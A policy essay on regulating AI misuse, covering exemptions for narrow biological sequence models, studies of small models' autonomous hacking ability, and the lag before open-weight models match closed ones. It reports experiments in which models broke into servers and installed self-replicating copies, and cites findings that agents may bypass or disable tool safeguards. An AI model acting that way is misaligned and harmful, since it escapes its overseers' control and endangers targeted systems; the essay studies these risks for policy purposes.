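In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why the balance shifts towards defence over time. She distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach, so regulators can keep track of the few companies there. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so restricting it means watching more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil made anyone with enough land a suspect.

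Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and would use it to prepare for that capability. She supports modest delays in openly releasing the most advanced models, because the delays lengthen the buffer. She warns that the buffer could still be too short, especially if AI advances very quickly or somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

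Her plan depends on knowing which capabilities are coming. Defenders learn that mainly from tests of the most advanced models, so somebody has to decide which developers must run the tests and share the results. A spending threshold could identify those developers without a compute threshold, but it could miss a small lab's cheaply trained model that was unusually good at one dangerous task.

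## Whether a narrow purpose makes a model safe to exempt

A model that is unusually good at one dangerous task may well be narrow. The generality tests in the EU's AI Act and the US state laws exclude narrow models however much compute went into them. This exclusion makes sense if generality is a good guide to danger, and for most narrow models it seems to be.

A weather model turns measurements of pressure, temperature and wind into a forecast. It can't write an email, look for a software flaw or make a plan, and training it with a hundred times more compute would only improve its forecasts. A transcription model could write down a bomb recipe that somebody read aloud, but it couldn't come up with one itself. Neither could escape its developer's control, because that takes planning across many kinds of task.

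Narrow models can still kill people, for example by missing a cancer on a scan or by misjudging a distance and crashing a car. But medical and road-safety regulators already deal with those products, while a frontier AI regulator would first have to build expertise in fields such as radiology.

Sector law mostly regulates products that a known company sells for a known purpose. It does much less to control a research tool that a university posts online and a stranger downloads. The case for exempting narrow models is therefore weakest where a single skill is dangerous in itself, and biology is the hardest example.

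### Models trained on biological sequences

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string that uses only four letters. A biological sequence model learns from these strings much as a language model learns from text, by predicting hidden letters. Evolution has eliminated most sequences that don't work, so a model that predicts well has learned something about what makes a protein function. Researchers use such models to predict a protein's shape, estimate the effects of a mutation or design new proteins for medicines.

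Two leading examples are ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, and Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation. The largest version of ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, so the usual formula gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2's total is a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of the threshold in the US state laws.

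Most biology models are far smaller. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models, including some frontier language models. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. The biology models for which Epoch AI had compute figures ranged from about 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP.

Biology models could take years to reach the frontier thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest protein language models had grown by a factor of about 3.7 a year since 2021, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. If compute grew at 3.7 times a year from the level of Evo 2, which was released in early 2025, a biology model would reach 10^26 FLOP in early 2028. If it only doubled each year, that would take until late 2030.

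Compute may also be the wrong thing to measure. Epoch AI thinks that the amount and quality of data limit these models more than compute does, and that compute might matter even less for misuse.

The generality tests probably exclude ESM3 and Evo 2 too, like most protein models. Epoch AI puts both in its "general-purpose" category, but they are general only compared with other biology models.

### How dangerous these models are

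GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* distinguishes the risks of biological tools from those of chatbots. The usual worry about chatbots is that they could help novices do what experts can already do, whereas some biological tools could advance the science and make deadlier attacks possible. Rules written for high-compute chatbots may therefore do little to reduce the risk from biological tools.

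RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have rated 57 of the most advanced AI tools for biology. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as Red, meaning high concern. Several of those could help predict how a pathogen might evade the immune system. Another 15 are Amber, meaning they need a closer look case by case. The remaining 29, about half, raised less concern even though they were state-of-the-art, so a rule for every biology model would mostly burden tools of less concern.

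These ratings are expert judgements about what a tool might enable. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a post on LessWrong, argues that few published studies directly measure the dangerous abilities of biological models. A catalogue can list a model's size and whether people can download it, but neither shows what somebody could do with it. Size is an especially poor guide because larger biological models have shown only modest or inconsistent gains over smaller ones.

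Developers rarely check for risks either. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for about 30 of the models in its survey, or 2.5%. Frontier language models accounted for 60% of those, which leaves about a dozen biology models. Many of the models without an assessment presumably don't need one, since a model that predicts whether a drug will bind to its target is unlikely to be used as a weapon. Still, RAND and its partner gave 13 tools their worst rating in a much smaller sample.

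As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2 and of the open-weight version of ESM3 left certain viral and other pathogen sequences out of the training data. Epoch AI warns that this protection is weak once the weights are public, because fine-tuning on the missing data can restore the lost ability.

A narrow purpose therefore does not by itself make a model safe, though none of this establishes that any current biological tool would make a catastrophe likely. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill.

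### The 10^23 threshold and what came after it

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", compared with 10^26 for other models. Companies with models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, including any on whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set its own.

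The biology threshold fitted awkwardly with the rest of the order, which aimed the reporting duty at "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that learn from broad data and work across a wide range of contexts, and a model trained only on protein data meets neither condition.

Very few models were above the threshold at first. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which covers nearly a hundred models, identifies xTrimoPGLM-100B as exceeding it. This protein model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers were Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotech company, so a US reporting duty would have been hard to apply to them. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and ESM3 and Evo 2 later used about 10 and 20 times the threshold amount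 of compute.

Epoch AI also found a gap in the word "primarily". A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from about 10 trillion tokens. The public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, or roughly 2 trillion tokens at 300 letters each. A developer could therefore include all of them and still have a model trained mostly on text. That model would be below the general threshold and exempt from the biological one, yet it might match or beat smaller models that the order did cover. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, had already been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, with biology as a minority of its data.

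In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. It deferred biological models to "a separate survey" (Federal Register, 2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal four months later.

None of the US frontier laws and bills compared earlier has a similar threshold for biology, and Executive Order 14409 tests only cyber ability. The newer federal biosecurity policies focus on experiments and materials. One, from July 2026, restricts dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful, and some research abroad. It replaces a fixed list of pathogens with a judgement about the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The policy also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s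 new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). But because it is a policy on research, someone who only trains and publishes a model may have no duties under it.

The other policy, from November 2026, covers synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more letters for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Laboratory machines that print DNA must reject jobs that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and institutions that violate it can lose their funding.

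Screening works no matter which model produced the design, but it may miss some because AI can produce sequences that don't resemble known threats. Upgraded screening tools catch some of these but need continual updating. The larger gap is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier.

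*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a Chinese classification with five levels of risk. AI applications that design pathogens fall in the "major" or "especially major" level. This classification doesn't need a compute threshold, but officials still have to decide which tools count as designing pathogens.

### When a narrow label hides a general model

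Suppose a company takes a leading general model, trains it further on medical records and sells it as a tool for writing hospital discharge letters. The model's parameters still hold much of what it learned about chemistry, code and planning. It may have become worse at those things, but only testing would show by how much.

The EU's generality test concerns what a model can competently do, so the new label shouldn't matter much. California's definition also depends on what the developer designed the model for, so this company could argue that it designed the model for letters, though a court might not accept that.

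The risk also depends on who holds the weights. If the company runs the model on its own servers and accepts only medical notes, customers can't easily use its other abilities, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can use the model for other work. A safer rule would presume that a fine-tuned version of a general model is still general unless its developer can show through testing that the other abilities are gone.

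Fine-tuning can also make it hard to separate language models from biological ones. Epoch AI gives the example of Llama-molinst-protein-7b, a general language model that its developers further trained on instructions about proteins, so that people could ask for protein designs in ordinary language. It wasn't "primarily" a biological model, so the 2023 order's lower threshold wouldn't have applied to it at any level of compute.

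### When a general agent uses a narrow tool

Even if a model stays narrow, a general model can also operate it. Many biological tools are hard to use because a person has to choose the right one, prepare the input, write code and interpret the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents could take over much of this work. Novices could then use tools that once required an expert, and experts could combine several tools to produce more sophisticated designs.

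A biological tool combined with an agent may be more dangerous than either alone, because the tool can produce designs that the agent can't, and the agent can plan and correct mistakes. The Forum cites a RAND study from June 2026 in which agents could already do some of the early work of choosing and operating biological tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) rates data analysis as low risk but laboratory work by agents as high risk, because the risk grows with autonomy. Its ratings are a rough guide for policymakers rather than a validated score.

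Most tools add nothing dangerous to an agent. A weather model, for example, just gives it a forecast. The Forum also leaves many classification and quality-control tools out of its main concerns.

A frontier law can cover an agent combined with biological tools if the agent's model is above the compute threshold. The model's developer can test it with the tools attached and watch how customers use them. Some companies already limit public access to agents that run such tools, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), though its interviews suggest that the safeguards often hinder legitimate research.

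This fails if the agent runs on an open-weight model below the threshold, because then the law covers neither part and no company can see what the user is doing. The tool's developer can't easily make up for this with built-in safeguards. The Forum cites other RAND experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It also expects agents to get better at rebuilding restricted tools from published papers and open-source code. A tool that an agent assembled for one user might have no developer for a regulator to contact.

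### What a special threshold for biology would need

A new biology threshold would have to separate a few dangerous tools from more than a thousand mostly harmless ones. Training data is the obvious place to start. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) suggested covering models trained on very large amounts of biological data with, for example, more than 10^26 operations, and models trained with less compute on "especially sensitive biological data" that isn't widely available. No known biology model is close to 10^26 operations, so for now only the condition on sensitive data would have any effect.

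Lawmakers could define that data by its content, such as particular kinds of information about dangerous pathogens. This would close the gap left by "primarily", because a general model trained on the data would be covered no matter how much text it was also trained on. Most biological data would fall outside the definition. Viral proteins make up about 2% of UniProtKB, a major protein database, and only some of those come from known pathogens. Of the 1,009 models in Epoch AI's survey whose training data it could identify, 38 had used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Some of those 38 are probably tools for tracking outbreaks or developing vaccines, so even this group would need sorting.

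A model might gain dangerous abilities without training on dangerous data. All living things share ancestry, and *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* raises the possibility that a model could learn much of the same biology from distantly related organisms. If so, a definition based on pathogen data would miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Restricting the data, as RAND recommended in August 2026, would also achieve less. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that the same tools and datasets are contributing to medical advances.

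Fine-tuning makes a compute threshold harder to choose. Training Evo 2 on another billion letters of DNA would take 6 × 40 billion × 1 billion operations, or 2.4 × 10^20, about a four-hundredth of the old 10^23 threshold. A law that counted only the new training would miss the fine-tuned model, while one that also counted the original training would cover every fine-tuned version of Evo 2, including one for breeding wheat. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by counting all the compute but covering only models that used sensitive data at some stage. The threshold could then be fairly low, since the data condition would already exclude most models.

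Someone would also have to find out what the covered models can do. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological ability is harder to observe and measure than cyber ability, and that its danger thresholds are less well defined. A tester can try a cyberattack on a simulated network, but nobody should make a dangerous virus to see whether a design works. Testers would have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert judgement, and would sometimes be wrong.

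Universities produce most of the publicly documented biology models, and a revenue test like California's would exempt them altogether. Few research groups could pay for an outside evaluation, so the testing body would probably need public money, as well as secure facilities and biologists who could judge the results. RAND's planned observatory will track new tools and let developers rate their own, which could help the testing body choose what to test, but RAND doesn't intend those ratings as safety certificates. The testing body could begin with the 13 tools rated Red in the existing index and then test the 15 rated Amber.

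## Whether small models can carry out cyberattacks on their own

Cyber ability is easier to test than biological ability, because a tester can let a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets. The case for exempting small models depends on the claim that they lack autonomous cyber competence, meaning the ability to plan and complete a long cyberattack without human help. Several studies from 2026 offer mixed evidence on that claim.

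Part of the confusion comes from mixing up three abilities. The easiest is recognising a flaw in a piece of code that somebody has already picked out. Finding a flaw in a whole codebase is harder, since an operating system can have millions of lines and nearly all of them are fine. The third is completing an attack on a network, which requires a model to break into one machine, use it to reach others and recover from its mistakes. Only the third amounts to carrying out a cyberattack autonomously, but much of the public argument has been about the first.

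### Recognising a flaw in code the model is shown

In the best-known test, run by the start-up Aisle and cited by R Street, eight cheaper models all recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos had found. Aisle's founder and chief scientist, Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* in April 2026 that he had given each model only the function containing the flaw. The smallest model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 21 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B are just over the 30-billion-parameter cut-off for a small model, and the other five are either much larger or of undisclosed size.

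After Fort published the results, a reader noticed that GPT-OSS-20B also reported the flaw in the repaired version of the function. Fort repeated the test and got the same wrong answer all three times. He ran six models three times on both versions, and only GPT-OSS-120B, which has 117 billion parameters, was right every time. GPT-OSS-20B had correctly worked out how far the faulty code could overrun its memory, so it wasn't just guessing. But a model that reports the flaw both before and after the repair can't be used to determine whether the code is safe.

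The models differed more on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. GPT-OSS-120B produced a full explanation of the problem after a single prompt, and Kimi K2, a much larger model, produced most of one. GPT-OSS-20B missed the flaw, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, got worse results from bigger models later that month. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the company ran three leading closed models and two it classes as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, eight times each on the same two flaws. Semgrep judged that no model identified either flaw correctly when given the whole file, and that none did so reliably when given only the function.

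Much of the difference comes from the prompts. Fort told the models what the FreeBSD function did and which part of its input came from outside. For the OpenBSD flaw, he suggested they think about a kind of behaviour that was central to the problem. Semgrep only asked the models to find the vulnerability. A model given a whole file also has to choose which function to examine, and Fort had already made that choice.

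Some of the remaining difference comes from scoring. Semgrep gave full marks for the FreeBSD flaw only if the answer included certain technical details, and no model supplied them. But when given only the function, all three closed models identified the right kind of error in every run, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven of eight. On that part of the test, the two companies' results are closer than their headlines. The models struggled when given the whole file, and the best, GPT-5.4, gave a partly correct answer in two of eight runs.

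Semgrep's results provide little direct evidence about small models. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Qwen 3.6-plus isn't known to be small either. If leading closed models do poorly when given a whole file and a plain prompt, GPT-OSS-20B probably would too, but that is a guess.

Both companies also have a commercial interest in their findings. Aisle's product can use models from different suppliers, so the company benefits if customers believe, as Fort puts it, that "the moat is the system, not the model". Semgrep concluded that language models work best when conventional software first picks out suspicious code, which is close to what it sells. Fort is fairly open about his test's limits. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and notes that he gave the models no tools and didn't ask them to carry out an attack.

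### Finding a flaw in a whole codebase

Aisle's next test addressed the objection that it had shown the models where to look. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that sends every file in a codebase to a model. The model first writes a short briefing on the file, then looks for flaws, then reviews its own findings several times. With this program, GPT-OSS-20B found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three runs on the complete 1,653-line file. In all three runs on the repaired file, it correctly did not report the flaw, so the program seems to have corrected the model's earlier tendency to raise false alarms. Qwen3 32B found the flaw in one of three runs. Fort's published results for the program don't include the harder OpenBSD flaw.

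Fort then used GPT-5.4 nano, a cheap closed model whose size OpenAI doesn't disclose, to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The model kept hundreds of findings after reviewing them itself, and Aisle's staff examined the 30 to 40 most promising with help from coding assistants. Several were real, unfixed bugs, including a memory error that had apparently been there for 26 years. All of Aisle's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100.

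In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security trainer clearbluejar independently reran Aisle's program on about 50 FreeBSD files with two local models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B, and got messier results. Both models failed to report the famous flaw on the first run. When clearbluejar repeated the step where each had failed, Gemma found the flaw 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20B kept it in its final list 11 times out of 14. A single run is therefore a poor guide to what these models can do.

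False alarms were the bigger problem. Gemma's first run reported 30 findings as valid, but only one was a real defect. GPT-OSS-20B's 21 findings were about as unreliable. clearbluejar then had each model check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which cut the lists to five and four findings respectively. Someone would still have to review those, which would take about an afternoon.

The largest test of this kind, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), also comes from Aisle. It gave ten cheaper models the files containing 95 real flaws from eight software projects, with four attempts at each. GPT-OSS-20B found 40 of the flaws. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which is slightly too big to count as small but has only 3 billion active parameters, found 50, and the best closed model found 65. The typical model found 31% of the flaws in code written in C, the language of most operating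 systems and much of the internet's basic software, compared with 81% in JavaScript.

These scores probably overstate the models' ability. Simecek and colleagues told them which files to examine, usually fewer than about a thousand lines in total. Aisle's own AI system had discovered all 95 flaws, so the collection excludes any that are too hard for AI to find. It also contains no clean code, so it can't measure how often a model raises a false alarm.

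A model of about 20 billion parameters can therefore help find real flaws in large codebases, if a program does the searching and somebody checks the results. Aisle has published the program, so getting it isn't much of an obstacle. The checking matters more, especially for defenders, who have to examine every alarm or risk missing a flaw. An attacker needs only one usable flaw and can ignore most of the alarms, but still has to turn that flaw into an attack, which so far has usually required a person.

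### Short attacks on a single target

Some studies have tested whether small models can do that part too. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, gave models a description of a known flaw and asked for a file that would crash the faulty program. They tested seven models from the Chinese Qwen family, some also in compressed versions, on ten tasks with three attempts at each.

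| Model | Total parameters | Six easier tasks (18 runs) | Four harder tasks (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 14 solved | 0 solved |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 12 solved | 0 solved |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 17 solved | 1 solved |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 17 solved | 4 solved |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 17 solved | 4 solved |
| Qwen3.8 27B, compressed | 27 billion | 13 solved | 8 solved |

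The compressed version did better on the harder tasks partly because it ran faster, while the uncompressed one often hit the two-hour time limit. An empty file would have solved two of the easier tasks. Making a program crash also falls far short of taking control of a computer.

Even so, the 27-billion-parameter models got better at the harder tasks without getting bigger. The rise from one success to four is small enough that it could be partly luck, but eight is harder to attribute to luck. In nearly every run García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failures, the model identified the right function and cause. The models mostly failed because they couldn't build a file that was exactly right, or didn't notice what was wrong with the one they had built.

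Much smaller models struggle even with student exercises. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) tested Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, which have roughly 2 and 4 billion effective parameters and both fit in less than 6 gigabytes of memory. The exercises came from picoCTF, a competition designed for high-school students, in which players solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

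With an ordinary scaffold, E2B solved 14% of the exercises and E4B solved 23%. Nordio and Lotto then built a scaffold in which one copy of the model planned and another carried out the plan, so that the details of execution didn't interfere with planning. With this scaffold, E2B solved 19% and E4B solved 39%. Giving each model five tries with the ordinary scaffold did slightly better, at 25% and 41%, but used more computation. E4B could not solve 58% of the exercises with either scaffold.

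Hints and a better scaffold together can help a small model far more than either does alone. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) set up 12 Linux computers, each with one planted weakness. The model started with an ordinary user's account and had to gain full control of the machine within 40 rounds. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both released in 2024, each succeeded on only one of the 12 computers, even in the best of three attempts.

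A better scaffold alone helped these two models only a little. With just a one-line hint about where to look, Llama succeeded on one more computer and Qwen did no better. With both the scaffold and the hint, each model succeeded on eight of the 12 computers, as many as GPT-4o, a leading closed model of 2024, did with hints alone. Llama 3.1 70B, which is too large to count as small, rose from two to ten. With the better scaffold, the small models could often exploit a weakness once they knew roughly where it was, but they were bad at finding it on their own.

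It's debatable whether a model that needs such hints is still acting alone. Probst and colleagues point out that standard scanning tools often provide similar information, so an attacker might be able to automate the hint as well. But they wrote the hints for this experiment knowing what the weakness was, and a scanner's output would presumably also contain a lot of irrelevant material.

### Long attacks on a network

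A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can see whether a model completes a whole attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compares Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with alias2-mini, a specialised security model that organisations can run on their own hardware. The paper describes alias2-mini as a smaller model suitable even for embedded devices, which suggests but doesn't establish that it has fewer than 30 billion parameters.

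On a set of eight networks with up to 30 machines each, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags with an hour for each network, and alias2-mini captured none. On Dante, a commercial training network with 15 machines and 27 flags, Opus 4.6 captured 14 in about eight hours and alias2-mini captured one. These results are the most direct evidence that small models can't complete long attacks, but they come from only one small model.

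The same model, alias2-mini, did much better as a defender than as an attacker. On two of the eight networks, it protected as many flags from Opus 4.6, or almost as many, as a second copy of Opus 4.6 did. But a defender can start with administrator access and a list of machines to protect, while an attacker has to explore. Some of these defences also worked by cutting servers off from the network, which few businesses could tolerate. In a more complicated exercise modelled on a company's network, alias2-mini's defence failed and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines.

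The strongest evidence on the other side came in May 2026 from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked models to break into a server, take control of it and set up a working copy of a model there, without human help. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Runs that completed the whole task |
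|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Qwen3.6-27B is a small model that ran on a single data-centre chip. Its tie with GPT-5.4 isn't a fair comparison, because the closed models used a different scaffold and had to copy a larger Qwen model instead of themselves. But the 33% is impressive even without the comparison. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B broke into a server and installed a copy of itself, which then attacked the next server. The chain continued through three servers with different weaknesses, in the US, Finland and India. It took 2 hours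 and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

The targets were easy, though. Each server had one low-difficulty weakness and no defences, and the model didn't have to find its target. Every server in the chain also had a chip powerful enough to run the copy, which most computers in a hospital or a bank don't have. That would limit the model's spread, but it wouldn't stop the model from stealing data or shutting a machine down.

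The largest test of attacks across several machines did not include any small models. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to build 1,148 simulated networks, called RangeBench. In each network, the attacker must take over three machines in turn, each of which gives access to the next. The models had one attempt of up to an hour at each network.

| Open-weight model | Success with only an address and a goal | Success when told the network layout and the flaws |
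|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.1% | 36.2% |

All three are far above the cut-off for a small model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion, of which about 40 billion are active, according to Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), a personal news digest. Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI, whose earlier Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters.

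As with the small models on Linux computers, success depended heavily on knowing where the flaws were. Even when the models knew this, between a quarter and nearly two fifths of the runs that took the first machine failed before the third. A model with 27 billion parameters would probably do worse than these three on the same networks, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test one.

### Cheaper models are not necessarily small

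In August 2026, the security company XBOW said that cheaper models could now finish long hacking tasks. Its head of AI, Albert Ziegler, says in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that attackers can afford to give cheap models more time, so the models "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". He says that half a year earlier, an open-source model "would just get lost" on a long task.

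CyberScoop calls GLM-5.2, Grok 4.5, Opus 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.1 "smaller models", but they aren't small enough to fit on a home computer. The last three are closed models of undisclosed size. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 would take up about 377 gigabytes and need at least five data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* reports tests of models on real web applications in which the company had previously found flaws. The models ran inside XBOW's own scaffold, mostly without access to the source code. GLM-5.2 performed like a strong closed model from several months earlier, and Mythos still outperformed it. That roughly matches AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. XBOW sells automated security testing,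 so it benefits when companies worry about cheap attacks, but its account of GLM-5.2 is fairly restrained.

XBOW's point about extra attempts could also apply to small models, since they are even cheaper. But extra attempts help only if each one has some chance of succeeding. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' tests, about half the runs that submitted anything solved the task with their first file. From the third file onward, the chance of success was only about 3% per try. One run of a 27-billion-parameter model submitted 243 files, all with the same mistake. Other runs of the same model avoided that mistake, so starting again from scratch may help more than continuing a failing run.

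### Which version of the claim survives

Qwen3.6-27B, a small model, completed a multi-step attack on its own in a third of its runs, without hints about the weakness. Defenders of an exemption can rightly say that an undefended server with an easy flaw is nothing like a power grid. Such a server may be more like a small hospital or a school, where defences are often weak.

The evidence supports the claim much better for models below about 10 billion parameters. These models solved none of the harder crash tasks, failed most of the student exercises and, with an ordinary scaffold and no hints, took over one Linux computer in 12. A better scaffold without hints raised that rate only slightly. The main reason for caution is that the Linux study used models from 2024, and a newer model of the same size might need less help.

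Models with 20 to 30 billion parameters are the difficult case. They can recognise many flaws, and with a good scaffold they can find some in large codebases. The best of them can also carry out a short attack on an easy target. In these studies, no model of this size was shown to cross a realistic network of many machines without being told where the flaws were. But the only model that failed at such a task and might be this small was alias2-mini. At this size, the claim that small models can't carry out cyberattacks on their own remains unrefuted mostly because testers haven't tried Qwen3.6-27B or its successor on the same networks.

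Total parameter count is also only a rough guide to hacking ability within this range. In Palisade's experiment, the 27-billion-parameter model outperformed both 35-billion-parameter models, which use only 3 billion parameters at a time. A law that exempted small models based on total parameters could therefore exempt a model that is better at hacking than some of the models it covers.

The missing test would be to run a current 27-billion-parameter model on RangeBench, or on AISI's simulated corporate network, with a good public scaffold and only a starting address. Repeated success would overturn the claim for small models in general. Even a low success rate would be enough, because a model that succeeded 1% of the time would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. If each attempt took an hour on one chip at $2 an hour, all 300 would cost an attacker $600.

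The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models failed all 24 of their runs on the harder crash tasks, but this doesn't rule out a low success rate. A model with a 1% chance of success on each run would still fail all 24 about 79% of the time.

Success on an undefended range still wouldn't show that a small model could cause a catastrophe. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that AI defenders could stop even Opus 4.6 from capturing a single flag on some networks. To support or convincingly refute step 3 of the argument for an exemption, testers would have to include defenders who respond during the attack.

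## How fast capabilities reach smaller and open-weight models

Even if no small model can complete a long cyberattack today, one may be able to later, because abilities that first appear in the leading closed models keep appearing in other models. They spread when another developer publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things, or when someone gets the same ability into a smaller model. An ability can reach open-weight models without reaching small ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, is open-weight, but its 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so hardly anyone can run it at home.

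### From closed models to open-weight ones

The lag of four to seven months mentioned earlier comes from a study that AISI published in July 2026. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had done about as well. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the open-weight model that matched it.

The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, breaking a cipher or working out what a compiled program does. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

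The second test used AISI's simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines in four parts of the network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on the short tasks | Result on the corporate network | Cost of a full network run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Got as far as Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | $46 |
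| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the new range really describes GLM-5.2. On the network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't the best at hacking when it came out, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag there must be longer than seven months.

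GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. None of them has active defenders. Only eight of the short tasks are at expert level, which limits that evidence too. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

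Price may matter as much as the lag. A full network run with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 cost about $85, enough for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

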